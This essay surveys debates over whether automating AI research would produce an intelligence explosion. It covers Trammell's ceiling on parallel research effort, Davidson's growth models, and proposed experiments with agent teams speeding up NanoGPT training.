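Another objection is that companies may already have a balanced mix of labor and compute. A wheat farmer with 100 times less water would harvest much less, but 100 times more water might hardly help. The post argues that this probably matters little for AI. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and researchers are still making progress, so progress doesn't seem to depend on keeping compute per researcher within a narrow range.

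A commenter replied that the scarce input might be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. That number has not grown in the same way, because the models have grown along with the computing power. The post's author suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, trained with perhaps a thousandth of the computation, and estimated that this would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found this strategy plausible, but doubted that models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have been enough for researchers to develop techniques such as learning from human feedback.

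As its last defense of symmetry, the post imagines aliens who really are 50 times slower than people. They would see NormalCorp the way people see AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to deny that faster labor would help much, and humans have no obvious reason to think they are in a better position to judge. But AI companies could look for such a reason by varying the labor available to similar projects and measuring whether progress is already close to the limit set by compute.

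### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell argues that there is a limit to how much research effort people can use productively at once, whereas growth models with a constant λ imply that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, carrying it out simultaneously and combining the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that current parallelization technology can use.

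In Trammell's hypothetical robot factory, a simulator that let engineers test many changes at once would raise the ceiling. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more compute. He thinks such technology has usually kept up in the past, but automated research could make the number of researchers grow much faster than the tools for organizing them improve.

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and these find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add feedback between fields of research and from economic output to research funding. In their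 simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

Trammell's ceiling changes what happens at each step of the loop. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient, so four times as many researchers fit on the same chips, while the next improvement of the same percentage takes twice as much effort. Suppose also, for simplicity, that λ equals 1 below the ceiling. There are three cases.

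| Rise in the effort that researchers can use | Effect on the speed of progress | Trammell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Doubles | 1: the usual explosion |
| Threefold | Rises by half | 2: a slower explosion |
| Twofold | Stays the same | 3: steady exponential growth |

In the third case, automation can still raise the growth rate, for example through the one-time gain from replacing people with copies that coordinate more easily, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. If usable research effort rises less than twofold, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers has quadrupled.

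The usual test for an explosion is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. In the model, if algorithms have improved more slowly, self-improvement on a fixed number of chips won't explode. If they have improved faster, Trammell thinks we also need to know how quickly parallelization technology advances, since all three cases remain possible. The ceiling limits research, so it wouldn't prevent an economy from growing faster by building robots that build more robots.

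Davidson has criticized the model. A commentator who summarized Trammell's paper thought the objections that were sound applied to using the model to predict when AI will reach a given level, but not to using it to predict how quickly progress would accelerate afterwards.

Davidson admitted that his own assumption that more copies always help in the same proportion is extremely unrealistic. But most of the "copies" in his model stand for more intelligent researchers. For example, he might treat one researcher who is somewhat better than average as equivalent to three average researchers, who together make progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further increase in ability has the same effect. This may underestimate the benefit of intelligence, since a genius may do what no number of average people could. He hopes this roughly cancels out overestimating the benefit of numbers.

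This reply is reasonable if AI researchers mainly become smarter, but it doesn't apply if a company mainly runs more of them. Smarter researchers might also find better ways to divide their work, which would raise Trammell's ceiling. A model that converts ability into headcount can't represent this effect, and nobody has measured whether the two errors in Davidson's model are similar in size.

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers would compare how far each group gets in a fixed period and find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or make the group harder to coordinate. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise. Every group starts at the same point,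 so the comparison helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of later improvements.

Agents can already do this kind of work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps NanoGPT needs to reach a target performance. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A hundred agents with the same computing budget each would need about 700,000 hours. The experimenters should also run the larger groups on a fixed number of chips. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a larger group did better because it had more researchers or because it ran more experiments.

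Trammell's paper also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works about as well without the others, different people could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in sequence. Such a study would be much cheaper than a new experiment, but it would show only whether the improvements could have been found in parallel, not whether real groups could have organized the work.

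### People, AI or compute

Davidson and Greenblatt disagree about whether λ is closer to 0.4 or 0.55, and part of their disagreement is about how efficiently human groups scale. Better data on laboratories that suddenly grew or shrank could narrow the disagreement, if we know how much their equipment changed. But even a precise value of λ for humans would not show how much AI copies gain from shared knowledge or lose from thinking alike.

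The disagreement between Trammell and the usual growth models is mainly about how quickly AI can learn to organize larger groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that current evidence favors the skeptics. He finds that parallel agents help solve many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and are far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume. However, those models depend on how much faster a larger population makes research progress, which scores on hard problems don't directly measure. Naam also extrapolates from experiments with small groups to a billion agents, although he acknowledges having less data than he would like.

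Inference Magazine and the slow-corporations argument differ mostly on compute. To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether results from small experiments hold for larger models, and how much more a company learns from the same chips when it adds researchers. Forethought's podcast points out that AI companies hold the relevant data, and discusses the case for making it public.
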